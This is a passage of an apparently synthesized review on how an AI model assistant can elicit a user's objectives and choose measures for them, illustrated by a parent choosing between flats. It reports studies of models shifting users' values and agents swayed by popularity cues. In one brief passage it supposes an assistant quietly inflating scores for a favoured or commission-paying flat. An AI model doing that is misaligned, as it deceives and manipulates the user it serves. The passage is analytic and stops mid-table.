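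Although people recognise many objectives when shown a list, the 2010 experiments suggest that an assistant that starts with one would lead them to miss more of their own. Bond and colleagues gave 158 new MBA students one of three forms for listing their objectives. One form was blank, another had category headings such as "personal costs", and the third began with four examples: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course. The students given examples later recognised 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those given blank forms. The examples seem to have kept their attention on reputation. An assistant that opens with "for example, price, location and rating" may likewise keep the parent's attention on those three objectives.

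Category headings at the start did not help either, and people again missed an average of 7.9 objectives. A second attempt did help when people were given a reason to make it. In a further experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts to add more. All but the first prompt began with an explanation that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

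| Prompt | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 |
| Explanation, then "any additional" objectives | 2.77 |
| Explanation, then at least three more | 3.08 |
| Explanation, then at least six more | 3.90 |
| Explanation, then at least nine more | 4.87 |
| Explanation, then any more under four headings | 3.56 |

The additions were as important to the students as their first ideas, averaging 7.2 out of 9 against 7.3. Asking "Anything else?" is close to useless. A few sentences of explanation produced five times as many additions, and setting a target produced still more. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their first list. This takes no knowledge of the subject, so an assistant could do it for any decision. Some people will presumably reach the target by splitting one objective into two, but the check for double counting should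 catch this.

Of 78 students in the same paper who reflected on why they had missed objectives in choosing a poster, 36 per cent said they had thought too little and 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly. The data from 2008 fit the second explanation. Students choosing an MBA named an average of 2.6 objectives from the category they covered best and 0.6 from the one they covered worst. Had they drawn evenly from all categories, the expected figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4. People seem to stay on one line of thought, so an assistant helps most by suggesting objectives from a category the user has barely touched, and least by elaborating on what the user has just said.

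### How good the assistant's suggestions are

The second step relies on the assistant to supply objectives the user forgot. Simon and Siebert tested how well an AI system does this on its own. They chose six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* that had each carefully developed a set of objectives. The papers covered evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, energy for the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving, and early drug development.

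Simon and Siebert gave GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, two prompts for each decision. The simple prompt asked in one sentence for a set of objectives, each beginning with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt added definitions of nine properties that Keeney considers desirable in a set of objectives, and told the model to give fundamental objectives rather than means. Simon and Siebert scored each of the twelve resulting lists on each property, from 1 (strongly disagree that the list has it) to 7 (strongly agree).

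| Property | What it requires | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Clear to everyone involved | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | A clear measure can capture each objective | 5 |
| Operational | The information needed to judge options is obtainable | 5 |
| Essential | Only objectives needed to find the best option | 3 |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
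| Complete | Everything that might reasonably affect the choice | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | Each objective can be judged separately from the rest | 2.75 |
| Concise | Very similar objectives are grouped together | 2 |

The top four properties apply to individual objectives, and the rest mostly apply to the list as a whole. GPT-4o Mini wrote sensible individual objectives but combined them into poor lists, most of which had 20 items. Both evacuation lists omitted the danger to rescuers, the effect on friends and relatives, and keeping the property in operation. Both driving lists omitted speed and comfort but included response time, which matters only because it affects safety.

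The results show that a list full of measurable objectives can leave out important ones, but they don't show that the model chose objectives because they were easy to measure. That explanation would account for the high measurability scores and low completeness scores, but it doesn't fit the omissions very well. The model left out speed, which is about as measurable as anything in driving, and injured rescuers, who are as easy to count as injured residents.

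The detailed prompt hardly helped. Of the 54 scores (nine properties for six decisions), 15 rose, ten of them by only half a point, and six fell. The model mostly didn't follow the instruction to leave out means objectives. For this model at least, a line in the instructions therefore couldn't replace asking the "why" questions.

For two of the decisions, cybersecurity and drug development, Simon and Siebert tried two ways of getting better lists of objectives, separately and together. In one, they added step-by-step guidance to the detailed prompt, describing nine devices that help people articulate objectives, such as imagining an ideal option. In the other, they criticised the first list as experts and asked for a revision, without revealing the right answer.

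They reported the effects as Cliff's delta, which suits scores that have an order but no fixed distance between them. It compares every score under the new method with every score under the old one:

δ = (pairs where the new score is higher − pairs where it is lower) / all pairs

A delta of 1 means that every new score is higher than every old one, 0 means that neither side tends to be higher, and −1 means that every new score is lower than every old one. With 18 scores on each side, there are 324 pairs. For expert critique, the new score was higher in 75 more pairs than the old score was, so its delta is 75/324, or 0.231. Step-by-step guidance had a delta of 0.167. The detailed prompt had a delta of only 0.060 when compared with the simple one over all six decisions.

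Simon and Siebert report a delta of 0.386 for the combination, but applying the same formula to their printed scores gives about 0.52. Their deltas for the two separate methods do match the printed scores. The combination did best on either number. When each property is compared with itself, 14 of the 18 scores rose, two stayed the same and two fell.

Most of that gain came from trimming the lists. The combined method cut each list to six objectives, and the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug development. Completeness rose only from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. Prompting and critique were much better at removing means objectives than at finding missing objectives. The critique also required someone trained in decision analysis, and the parent has no such person at hand.

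One limit of the study is that Simon and Siebert scored the lists themselves, knowing that an AI had written them. Their separate ratings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and at least one of each original paper's authors reviewed the scores, leading to a few adjustments. MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), a summary from Siebert's university, describes several leading models as taking part, but all the scored lists came from GPT-4o Mini. The researchers ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly the same faults, except that Gemini's lists were shorter. All of these models are now old, and a current one might well do better.

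The benchmark may also overstate the model's ability in one case. The model's most complete lists, which scored 6 and 5.5, were for defence energy, and the original paper had taken those objectives from public documents that the model had probably seen in training. No public document sets out what one particular parent wants from a flat. Simon and Siebert avoided personal decisions for the related reason that people want different things, so no reference list would be right for all of them.

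The suggestions still have some value. Keeney, who reviewed the two evacuation lists, thought them "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a serious analysis. In the second step, the assistant only has to help the user remember objectives. The students in the 2008 studies benefited greatly from a master list even though about half its items did not apply to them. Similarly, a list of twenty suggestions would be a decent reminder even if ten were useless, though it would be a poor set of criteria. *CritLens* (2026) treats AI-generated criteria for decisions based on reviews this way, by having users look for gaps and remove criteria that the model made up.

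Simon and Siebert tried their version of the procedure on the defence decision. Merging a made-up human list of nine objectives with an AI list of twelve left nine. The AI then improved the wording, and the researchers cut the list to six by combining two objectives and dropping two others. One of those dropped was operational readiness, which mattered only as a means to mission capability. They still suspected that one of the six, reducing the vulnerability of supplies, was a means rather than an end for anyone high enough in the organisation. If two specialists had such doubts about their list, an assistant shouldn't present the parent's list as final.

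### When the user has no answer yet

Users often don't yet know what they want, but the procedure so far assumes that they do and only need help remembering it. *Beyond expert users* borrows a distinction from economics to describe what people need to form a preference about a product feature. They can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as they are asked. For an experience feature, such as the style of a neckline, they need to see examples first. For a credence feature, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, most buyers need an explanation first because they lack the knowledge to choose.

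The paper builds these ideas into a user model called CoPref. A simulated user starts with preferences about a few features and forms preferences about others only when the agent takes an action that suits the feature. A question, an example or an explanation is enough for a search feature, but an experience feature requires an example and a credence feature requires an explanation.

To check whether real people are like this, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person faced questions on ten features and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten straight away, and 44 per cent asked for both kinds of help at some point. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent after an explanation. They needed help with different features, and gender was the only one that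 everybody treated alike. The sample is small, and any written answer counted as a preference, even one that someone might have made up to reach the next question. But the study shows that plain questions left gaps for every participant.

CoShop, the accompanying benchmark, tests whether agents cope with such users. It has 100 simulated users for each of its clothing, film and book catalogues. Each user is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the preferences formed during the conversation. The agent and user succeed together if the pick is the target.

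Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the full preferences from the start, but after a conversation, the user ended up with the right item 27.6 per cent of the time. The best result by any of the five models on a single catalogue was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent over the three catalogues when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations.

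The agents asked many questions, with medians between 6.5 and 9.5 per conversation. No model offered technical explanations, even though the instructions had summarised the theory of the three kinds of feature. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm what they had already said clearly, such as whether a stated wish was a strict requirement. In 37 per cent of its conversations, it stopped asking questions after two turns and started searching. Agents that did show examples often described only the features the user had already mentioned, so the user learned nothing new.

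GPT-4.1 Mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent when the researchers replaced its descriptions of items with full ones from the catalogue. Access to the customer's past ratings made little difference. In another test, simulated users with complete preferences and complete descriptions chose the target more often than the agents ranked it first. This is a reason to let well-informed users make the final choice.

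The size of the drop depends on assumptions in the benchmark. The simulation assumes that no question can draw out a credence feature, and it uses the customer's purchase history to decide which features are of that kind. For books, this method makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 users, though few readers need a technical explanation to say which authors they like. The test also counts only one item out of tens of thousands as correct, so a score of 27.6 per cent doesn't mean that the other users would have been unhappy. The lack of explanations is a more solid finding because it describes what the agents did.

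For the parent, the maximum rent is a search feature. Whether a small second bedroom would do is probably an experience feature, which the parent could decide by comparing two floor plans. Sound insulation between floors is a credence feature, and the parent wouldn't know how to answer "What impact sound rating do you need?" The assistant could explain that a low rating means hearing the neighbours' footsteps, and then ask again.

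It could also ask about the objective instead of the feature. Few people have a view on insulation ratings, but most can say whether footsteps overhead wake them. The "why" question moves the conversation from technical features of the flat towards the user's own life, where the user is the expert. The assistant will still need to explain, since the parent may never have thought about footsteps. Examples and explanations should come after the unaided list, because examples shown earlier can narrow it.

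### Whether the assistant shifts the values it elicits

A conversation that helps people form preferences can also influence those preferences. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 adults in the United States. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma in which personal interests clashed with obligations to others, such as a better-paid job in a city where the person's partner did not want to live. They then wrote advice for the person facing the dilemma and filled in a questionnaire on their own values.

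Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The prompt named no values and instructed the model to be a "thinking partner" without recommending anything. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma, and could not reply to it.

The questionnaire scored how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Its items run from 1 to 6. Relative to the readers, all three conversation groups moved towards personal values, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the scores before any AI was involved. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would take someone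 from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentiles. By the third round, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared.

Nearly all of the change came from higher ratings for values such as achievement, while concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. The direction of the change matches the preference for growth over care that Chen and colleagues found in the models' own choices. How favourably participants rated the assistant did not predict how far they moved, so they could not have been relying on a sense of being steered.

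The experiment doesn't show what in the conversation caused the shift. The groups that talked spent about four minutes longer on that round than the readers, so extra thinking time may account for some of it. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, and people may be easier or harder to sway when the decision is their own. Participants were not asked to list objectives during the conversations, so the effect of the elicitation procedure itself is unknown.

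A shift that fades within minutes can still matter, because the parent who discusses flats with an assistant may well choose one, or tell the agent to pay the deposit, before the conversation is over. Rahman and colleagues recommend that systems for eliciting values should measure them before the interaction, elicit them independently of it, or check them again later. The first step of the procedure already provides the early measurement, as long as the parent writes the list before the assistant says anything of substance. The assistant should keep that list unchanged and record who proposed each later item. For a two-year lease, it could also show the parent the final list the next day and ask whether it still looks right.

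If the parent had no view on footsteps before the assistant explained sound insulation, there was no earlier preference to distort, and helping the parent form one also meant influencing it. No record can remove this difficulty. CoPref avoids it by giving every simulated user a fixed target from the start. With real users, an assistant can at least make sure they know where an objective came from and can drop it without an argument.

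### How much elicitation is worth the user's time

All these steps take time, and people turn to an assistant partly to save time. CoShop capped its agents at 20 clarifying questions, based on earlier estimates of how many questions people will tolerate before they give up. The benefit of these steps is also less certain than the time they take, because the studies of missing objectives did not track how the decisions turned out.

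Much of the effort is avoidable, however. The most productive prompt in the 2010 experiments was one short paragraph, and it yielded nearly five more objectives per student. An assistant can skip questions that only confirm what the user has said. It also doesn't need to include every objective in the comparison. Bond and colleagues describe a decision with 30 objectives, of which perhaps five would enter the formal analysis, because some of the rest are unimportant and the implications of others are obvious without scoring.

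An assistant can sensibly stop asking questions when no plausible answer would change what it does next. Someone who orders milk every week has shown what they want, so the assistant doesn't need to ask why milk matters. A few questions are also enough when the choice is easy to reverse, or when one objective clearly dominates and has a natural measure, as when a traveller needs the earliest train to a funeral. A user's experience with a similar decision is a weaker reason to skip the questions, because among the 295 students, those who had just chosen an internship listed no more objectives than those who were still looking.

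For a choice such as a hotel room for one night, an assistant can usually learn the user's objectives by asking three questions. The first is what the user wants from the room. The second is what else matters, since most people forget about half of their objectives. The third is why the most specific item on the list matters. The user might answer the second by mentioning an early meeting, and the third by explaining that "central" means within walking distance of it.

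The parent's case calls for more effort, since a lease lasts two years and the listings omit what matters most. The assistant can focus that effort on where the options differ. Keeney insisted on starting with values but thought it useful to go back and forth between values and alternatives. Once the parent has written a list and the search has produced flats A and B, the assistant can look for differences that the list doesn't cover. If the list still omitted sleep, the bar under flat A would be a good reason to ask one more question.

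## Choosing or building a measure for each objective

The parent's list now has four fundamental objectives: lower cost, undisturbed sleep, evenings with the child, and the child's safety. An assistant needs a measure for each before it can compare flats. Professional analysts also set objectives before choosing measures. For *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a study of future energy supply, researchers interviewed stakeholders about their objectives, arranged the answers in a hierarchy, and only then defined 11 measures. One is a land-use factor from life-cycle assessment, which adds up environmental effects over a product's whole life. Someone who started from price lists and meter readings would probably not have thought of it.

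### Five properties of a good measure

Keeney and Gregory look for five properties in a measure. The table defines each property roughly as Franco and Montibeller do, and gives an example from the flat search of a measure that lacks it.

| Property | What it requires | A measure that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A clear link between what an option would do and how the measure describes it | "Good transport links", which could mean a bus stop outside or a fast train |
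| Comprehensive | Levels for the full range of possible consequences | A noise scale that ends at "some traffic", for a flat above a bar |
| Direct | Levels that describe the consequence itself, as far as possible | Kilometres to the office, for time with the child |
| Operational | Information that people can obtain in practice, on a scale that allows trade-offs | Hours slept in the flat, before anyone has moved in |
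| Understandable | A clear meaning for those who decide and those they must explain it to | An impact sound rating, for a parent who has never heard of one |

Numbers can be ambiguous, though they tend to be less so than words. "Minutes to the office" depends on the time of day and on whether the walk to the station counts. NASA's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (2010) deals with this by making the method of calculation part of the measure's definition. An assistant comparing arrival times should likewise use the same departure time for every flat.

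A measure can also cover too wide a range. If the score for evenings is 0 at 40 minutes, as in flat A, and 1 at 70 minutes, as in flat B, the flats differ by a full point. If the scale instead runs from 0 to 240 minutes, they differ by 0.125, so the evenings count for an eighth as much unless the parent adjusts the weight. Franco and Montibeller advise setting the ends of the scale at the least acceptable and the best feasible level.

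Whether a measure is understandable depends on who is deciding. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a paper on river rehabilitation, used objectives that lay people might struggle to understand. This was acceptable because only experts would use them. An assistant that helps the public can't assume that its users are experts.

A measure is direct if its scale describes the objective itself, even when the evidence for it is indirect. NASA uses the probability of losing the crew as a measure of astronauts' safety. Nobody can observe that probability, so engineers calculate it from a model with many inputs, but NASA still counts it as a natural measure. Similarly, an assistant can estimate how noisy a bedroom will be from a floor plan and a street map. The estimate may be wrong, but it is still an estimate of noise, so the assistant can use a direct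 measure even if the listings have no column for noise.

### Choosing among the three kinds of measure

Keeney and Gregory's paper also includes a decision model for choosing among natural, constructed and proxy measures. Franco and Montibeller recommend this model, and they usually prefer a direct measure to a proxy. If an objective has no direct measure, they suggest splitting it into parts that have one, without splitting it too far. They typically prefer a natural measure to a constructed one if the natural measure gives people a clear way to judge the options.

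NASA sorts measures by two questions, which the next table combines.

| | People can count or calculate it | Someone has to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the objective itself | Natural measure | Constructed measure |
| It describes something related | Proxy | Seldom, if ever, needed |

The last cell is nearly empty because someone who has to use judgment anyway may as well judge the objective itself. Therefore, when no natural measure exists, the choice is between a constructed measure and a proxy. NASA describes constructed measures as direct but perhaps not reproducible, and proxies as reproducible but perhaps incomplete.

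An assistant can turn this advice into questions to ask itself about each objective:

1. What fundamental objective is the measure for?
2. Is there a number in general use that describes it directly and has the other four properties?
3. If not, would two or three parts of the objective each have such a number?
4. If not, could a few levels in words describe it so clearly that two people with the same facts would pick the same level?
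5. Is the information for the direct measure obtainable with an effort that suits the decision?
6. If not, which proxy follows the objective most closely among these particular options, and how will the user learn about it?

Asking the third question risks splitting bias, in which people give an objective more weight when it appears as several items. To avoid this, the researchers in the river study worked from broad objectives down to narrow ones.

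An assistant that chooses measures for convenience starts near the end of this list. It considers the columns in the listings, which are all operational, without checking whether they are direct. Its mistake is to maximise ease, when a measure only has to be easy enough to use. Checking a timetable and reading a distance are both easy enough, so the assistant should choose the more direct one. The agent that filtered cafés by stars for a user who valued tradition made this mistake.

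The fifth question, which NASA suggests asking, is whether leaving out an objective could change the best course of action. If both flats have the same stairs and windows, the parent needs no measure of safety to choose between them. NASA also warns against dropping many objectives that are each unimportant but matter together.

### A scale for evenings with the child

The natural measure, minutes at home before the child's bedtime, may be enough for this comparison. A constructed measure is worth building if the minutes don't match what the parent values. Suppose the parent says some parts of the evening matter far more than others. The child has supper at 6:30, a bath at 7:00 and a story at 7:15, and goes to bed at 7:30.

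A hasty assistant might offer the levels "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" and "very poor", which tell nobody how to rate a flat. NASA's example of a constructed measure, for the support that a project has from its stakeholders, is more useful because each level describes a state of affairs. The top level requires at least two stakeholders who actively advocate the project and none who oppose it. At the bottom level, at least one is actively working against it. A scale for the parent's evenings could look like this:

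| Level | On at least four working days out of five, the parent gets home |
|---|---|
| 5 | by 18:00, with time to play before supper |
| 4 | by 18:30, in time for supper, bath and story |
| 3 | by 19:00, too late for supper but in time for bath and story |
| 2 | by 19:15, in time for the story only |
| 1 | after 19:15, when the story has begun or the child is in bed |

According to the timetable, the parent gets home to flat B at 18:20 by direct train (level 4) and to flat A at 18:50 by two buses (level 3).

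Trying unusual cases on a scale often reveals faults. On NASA's scale, a project with ten enthusiastic supporters and one stakeholder who has spoken against it gets a 2, the same as a project with one opponent and no supporters. Similarly, the scale for evenings would give a 1 to a parent who got home at 17:45 on three days and at 19:20 on the other two, despite the three long evenings. This doesn't matter here if the parent keeps regular hours, but the assistant shouldn't reuse the scale for a shift worker.

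The next test is whether two people would choose the same level for the same flat. Suppose the scale had left out "on at least four working days out of five". One person reads the timetable for flat A and chooses level 3. Another expects the parent to miss the second bus, wait twenty minutes and get home at 19:10, which is level 2. Both have read the scale correctly, so its wording is at fault. With the missing words restored, the level depends on how often the connection fails, and if it fails on more than one day in five, flat A belongs at level 2.

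For a scale that many people will use, two raters could score twenty flats separately. If they agree on 14, some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of flats the raters agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. If both raters use all five levels equally often, pₑ is 0.2, so κ is (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.63. The six flats they disagreed on are more useful than the statistic, because they show which levels need rewriting.

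Agreement on the levels doesn't make the steps between them equal in value. An additive model needs a score between 0 and 1 for each level, and it is tempting to use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The assistant can check this by asking how much extra rent each step would be worth. Suppose the parent gives these answers:

| Step | Worth per month | Score at the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | €20 | 0.14 |
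| From 2 to 3 | €30 | 0.36 |
| From 3 to 4 | €70 | 0.86 |
| From 4 to 5 | €20 | 1 |

The parent values the whole scale at €140 a month, and half of that comes from the step from level 3 to level 4, which means getting home in time for supper. Flat B offers that step but costs €40 more than flat A, so on cost and evenings alone, flat B is better by €30. If all the steps were equal, this one would be worth only €35 and flat A would be better by €5, even though the whole scale would still be worth €140.

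The answers in euros may be somewhat off, because the students in Huber and colleagues' experiments gave too much weight to whatever attribute they had to answer in. As a check, the assistant can ask whether the parent would prefer the step from 2 to 3 or the step from 3 to 4, without mentioning money.

### Whether AI makes constructed measures cheaper

Constructed measures have traditionally needed a specialist's time. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, a review of methods for judging medical treatments and equipment, found twenty studies that mentioned problems with defining criteria and constructing measures, or a lack of guidance on how to do so. A language model can draft a five-level scale in seconds and revise it when the parent objects, but someone still has to gather the facts about each flat and decide which level it fits.

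Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, tested whether GPT-4 could score policies against a set of criteria. They chose 13 policies that American local governments consider for climate and sustainability, such as food rescue programmes and bans on petrol leaf blowers. Nine of the 11 criteria covered quality of life, one covered limiting climate change (mitigation) and one covered coping with it (adaptation). Each query described one policy and one criterion and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, giving 143 ratings.

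For comparison, members of the research group scored 21 policies from 0 to 5 on each of the nine quality-of-life criteria. The scorers were mostly students who were informed about the policies but not experts in them. At least two people scored each policy on each criterion, and they could discuss and revise their scores before the researchers averaged them. This required at least 378 human judgments, so avoiding them could save considerable work.

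Eleven policies were in both exercises. The researchers ranked GPT-4's results with TOPSIS, a method that favours options close to the best scores and far from the worst. The human ranking combines nine decision methods, including TOPSIS.

| Policy | Rank from GPT-4's scores | Rank from people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Complete streets | 1 | 2 |
| Safe streets | 2 | 1 |
| Personal transport, such as electric cars and e-bikes | 3 | 3 |
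| Nature-based solutions, such as wetlands | 4 | 4 |
| Energy efficiency in buildings | 5 | 8 |
| Resilience hubs | 6 | 7 |
| Electric municipal vehicles | 7 | 10 |
| Green roofs | 8 | 6 |
| Congestion charges | 9 | 11 |
| Food rescue | 10 | 5 |
| Electric cooking | 11 | 9 |

Bina and colleagues call this rough agreement and conclude that GPT-4's scores can be a starting point for discussion. Agreement on the top four policies supports this. With TOPSIS alone, the human scores and GPT-4's put those four in the same order. But the rank correlation is 0.74 for all eleven policies and exactly zero for the lower seven. Splitting the list after seeing where the rankings agree exaggerates the contrast, and seven policies is a very small sample. Still, the scores look much more useful for finding the best few options than for ordering the rest, so they may be good enough for drawing up a shortlist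 of flats.

The study compared rankings rather than individual scores, so errors on single criteria could have cancelled out. The human scores are also an imperfect standard. Policies that were irrelevant to quality of life and policies that harmed it both scored zero, so the scale didn't distinguish between them. By Keeney and Gregory's standards, it isn't comprehensive.

GPT-4's scale had a bigger problem, because the prompt did not define any number from 1 to 10. When GPT-4 rated the leaf blower ban on mitigation, it supplied its own end points, from "negligible impact" to "transformative", and gave the ban 4 to 5. It gave the same ban a 6 for adaptation, without defining any levels. Anyone comparing the two ratings would conclude that the ban does more for adaptation, but GPT-4 described it as primarily a mitigation policy that helps with adaptation only indirectly.

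Describing each level of the scale would probably have reduced this confusion, but the experiment did not include such descriptions. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would apply a scale like the one for evenings. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

Some ratings also depend on personal facts that a general prompt leaves out. In the researchers' interviews, some people expected electric cars to save them time because they could charge at home, while others without convenient charging expected to lose time. A single score for "time, attention and convenience" is wrong for at least one group. An assistant that rates evenings without knowing when the child goes to bed would have the same problem.

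### When the scorer relies on surface cues

A model that has to rate quietness may rely on the wording of the listing and give a high score to any flat the landlord calls peaceful. The score appears under "quietness", but it is a judgment about an advertisement, which belongs in the cell that NASA leaves nearly empty. The parent can see that a star rating doesn't measure noise, but "quietness: 8 out of 10" looks like exactly what they asked for, so this substitution is harder to notice than ranking by stars.

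Experiments by Buecheler and colleagues give good reason to expect this failure. One sentence about a product's popularity was enough to sway the agents they tested. Those agents were choosing products rather than scoring them, but the same sentence could plausibly raise a score.

The pattern in Bina and colleagues' rankings might also have come from surface cues in the policy descriptions. GPT-4's scores ranked efficient buildings and electric municipal vehicles higher than people's scores did, and food rescue much lower. GPT-4 may have favored policies that sounded like climate policy, even on quality-of-life criteria. But electric cooking also sounds like climate policy, and it ranked lower with GPT-4 than with people. The researchers would have to rewrite the descriptions to test whether the wording affected the scores.

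Bina and colleagues found GPT-4's explanations sensible and took them as a reason to trust the scores. The two answers about leaf blowers suggest more caution, since both explanations are reasonable but the numbers conflict. Editing the descriptions is a better test. An auditor could add "a peaceful retreat" to flat A's listing while keeping the mention of the bar downstairs, which should leave the score for quiet unchanged. The auditor could then restore the original wording and remove the mention of the bar, which should raise the score. If the score changes after the first edit but not the second, it reflects the listing's promotional language rather than how quiet the flat is.

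Running the same model twice is a weaker check than asking two people. Both runs may react to the word "peaceful" in the same way, so they can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

The best protection is to leave the scorer little to judge. On the scale for evenings, the assistant first has to find the arrival time and how often the connection fails, and those facts determine the level. It should show the facts next to the level and write "unknown" when it has none. Quietness needs more judgment, but the assistant can still name the evidence, such as a ground-floor bar that closes at two.

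### The case for proxies

All this takes more effort than using a proxy, and a proxy is also easier for the user to check. The parent can look up the star rating or measure the distance on a map, but would find it hard to verify a 7 for quietness. Programmers like to measure a program by the tests it passes for much the same reason.

Proxies are also harder for an assistant to manipulate. Earlier tenants gave their star ratings before this search began, so the assistant could not have influenced them. If the assistant instead scores the flats itself and then recommends one, it could raise the score of a flat it already favours, or of one whose landlord pays a commission, and nobody could prove it.

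A proxy also requires fewer assumptions about the user. An assistant can report a distance of nine kilometres without assuming anything about family life, but if it builds a scale with a separate level for supper, it is guessing that supper matters to this parent. If the guess is wrong, the parent gets a precise answer based on someone else's priorities.

Proxies can be more accurate than direct measures. Suppose two people judge the quietness of many flats from the listings, and their scores correlate at only 0.36. If their errors are independent and about equally large, each person's scores correlate with the true quietness at √0.36, or 0.6. The number of late-opening bars within a hundred metres might correlate with it at −0.7, which would make the count a better guide than either person's scores. If the two people share some errors, because both trust the landlord's description, their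 scores correlate with the true quietness at less than 0.6.

These arguments are strong, but each has a limit. The parent can check that flat A has 4.8 stars, but not whether stars have anything to do with sleep. An assistant that can't change a proxy's value can still choose whichever of a dozen proxies favours the flat it prefers. Sorting by distance also presumes something about what matters, and the parent is less likely to notice that guess than one in a level that mentions supper. According to Fischer and colleagues, Keeney and Raiffa also argued that assessing preferences over proxies is complex. The parent can more easily say what supper with the child is worth than what a tenth of a star is worth.

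A proxy can also indicate the opposite of what it is meant to measure. NASA considers measuring stakeholders' support for a project by attendance at its fortnightly meetings. Someone who sees the project as a threat might attend every meeting to keep an eye on it, so high attendance could be a sign of opposition. A low rent could mislead the parent in the same way if it is low because of the bar.

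A proxy is therefore the right choice only when the direct measure is out of reach, takes more effort than the decision deserves, or is so unreliable that the proxy is more accurate. There must also be a reason to think that the proxy follows the objective among the options at hand, since a good record elsewhere isn't enough. Distance fails this test for flats A and B, because only one of them has a direct train. The assistant should look for any way the proxy could favour the worse option, choose the proxy before seeing which flat scores better on it, and tell the user that it is using a proxy.

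Some objectives inherently meet the first condition. NASA often wants a launch vehicle to be flexible, which means able to serve purposes nobody has defined yet. No natural measure of this flexibility can exist, so the handbook suggests a proxy, such as whether the vehicle could lift a heavier load. If the parent wants a flat that would still suit them after a change of job, the assistant could count the large employers within forty minutes by public transport. For undisturbed sleep, it should first try to judge the noise from the floor plan and the street map. If the listing doesn't show which way the bedroom faces, it can ask the landlord and use the number of nearby bars as a proxy until it gets an answer.

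## Stating how a proxy relates to the goal, and weighting it

Until the landlord answers, star ratings may be the only evidence the assistant has of how quiet a rental is. It has to decide how much weight to give the ratings relative to the rent. People tend to misjudge this, nearly always in the same direction.

### An experiment on pollution

Fischer and colleagues asked people to judge pollution control policies described in two ways. One description gave each policy's cost and the amount of pollution-related illness, both of which matter in themselves. The other gave the cost and the level of emissions, a proxy for illness. A person's answers about illness show how much cost they would accept to prevent it. Those answers, together with the amount of illness that emissions cause, determine how much cost the person should accept to cut emissions.

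Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than that. Tastes can't explain the difference, because each person's answers about emissions were compared with the same person's answers about illness. In simulated policy decisions, this error led to a large loss of expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The researchers tested three explanations. In the best-guess model, people presumably replace the emissions with their best guess of the resulting illness and ignore the uncertainty. In the worst-case model, they presumably assume the emissions will do as much harm as they could. In the relative-importance model, people start from a general attitude, such as "health matters more than money", and turn it into a weight without working out how much of one they would give up for the other.

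The results strongly favoured relative importance. This habit would lead to overweighting because health matters just as much when the description mentions only emissions, so people give emissions the full weight of health without discounting for the loose connection between the two. A best guess would already include that discount, at least for someone who minds each case of illness equally, so best guesses can't easily explain an error that almost everyone makes in the same direction.

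*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews other signs of the same habit. In one survey, people offered only 20 per cent more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4. In another, New Zealanders rated government services, some by their total usefulness and others by their usefulness per dollar. The two sets of ratings should have differed greatly, but both had a correlation of 0.55 with the logarithm of the service's cost. Baron concludes that people judge how important a kind of thing is and give little weight to how much of it is on offer. Most people say life matters more than money, but they feel tricked if someone then asks whether they would borrow $100,000 to give a random patient one more hour.

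### The weight a proxy should have

The rule that these people broke is a short multiplication:

w = v × b

Here v is the value of one unit of the goal, b is how much the goal changes for each unit of the proxy, and w is the weight of one unit of the proxy. For the flats, v is in euros per disturbed night avoided, b is in nights avoided per star, and w is in euros per star. If ratings are unrelated to noise, b is zero and stars should get no weight, however badly the parent sleeps.

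The rule assumes that each disturbed night is equally bad. If the tenth disturbed night in a month is much worse than the first, the average number of nights is no longer enough. The assistant then has to list how many disturbed nights there could be given the rating, assign a value to each possible number, and average those values, weighted by probability.

An invented example shows how much the weight can matter. Flats C and D are on a page where rents run from €900 to €1,300 and ratings from 3.8 to 4.8. They differ only in rent, rating and noise. Each number is scored from 0 for the worst on the page to 1 for the best.

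| | Flat C | Flat D |
|---|---|---|
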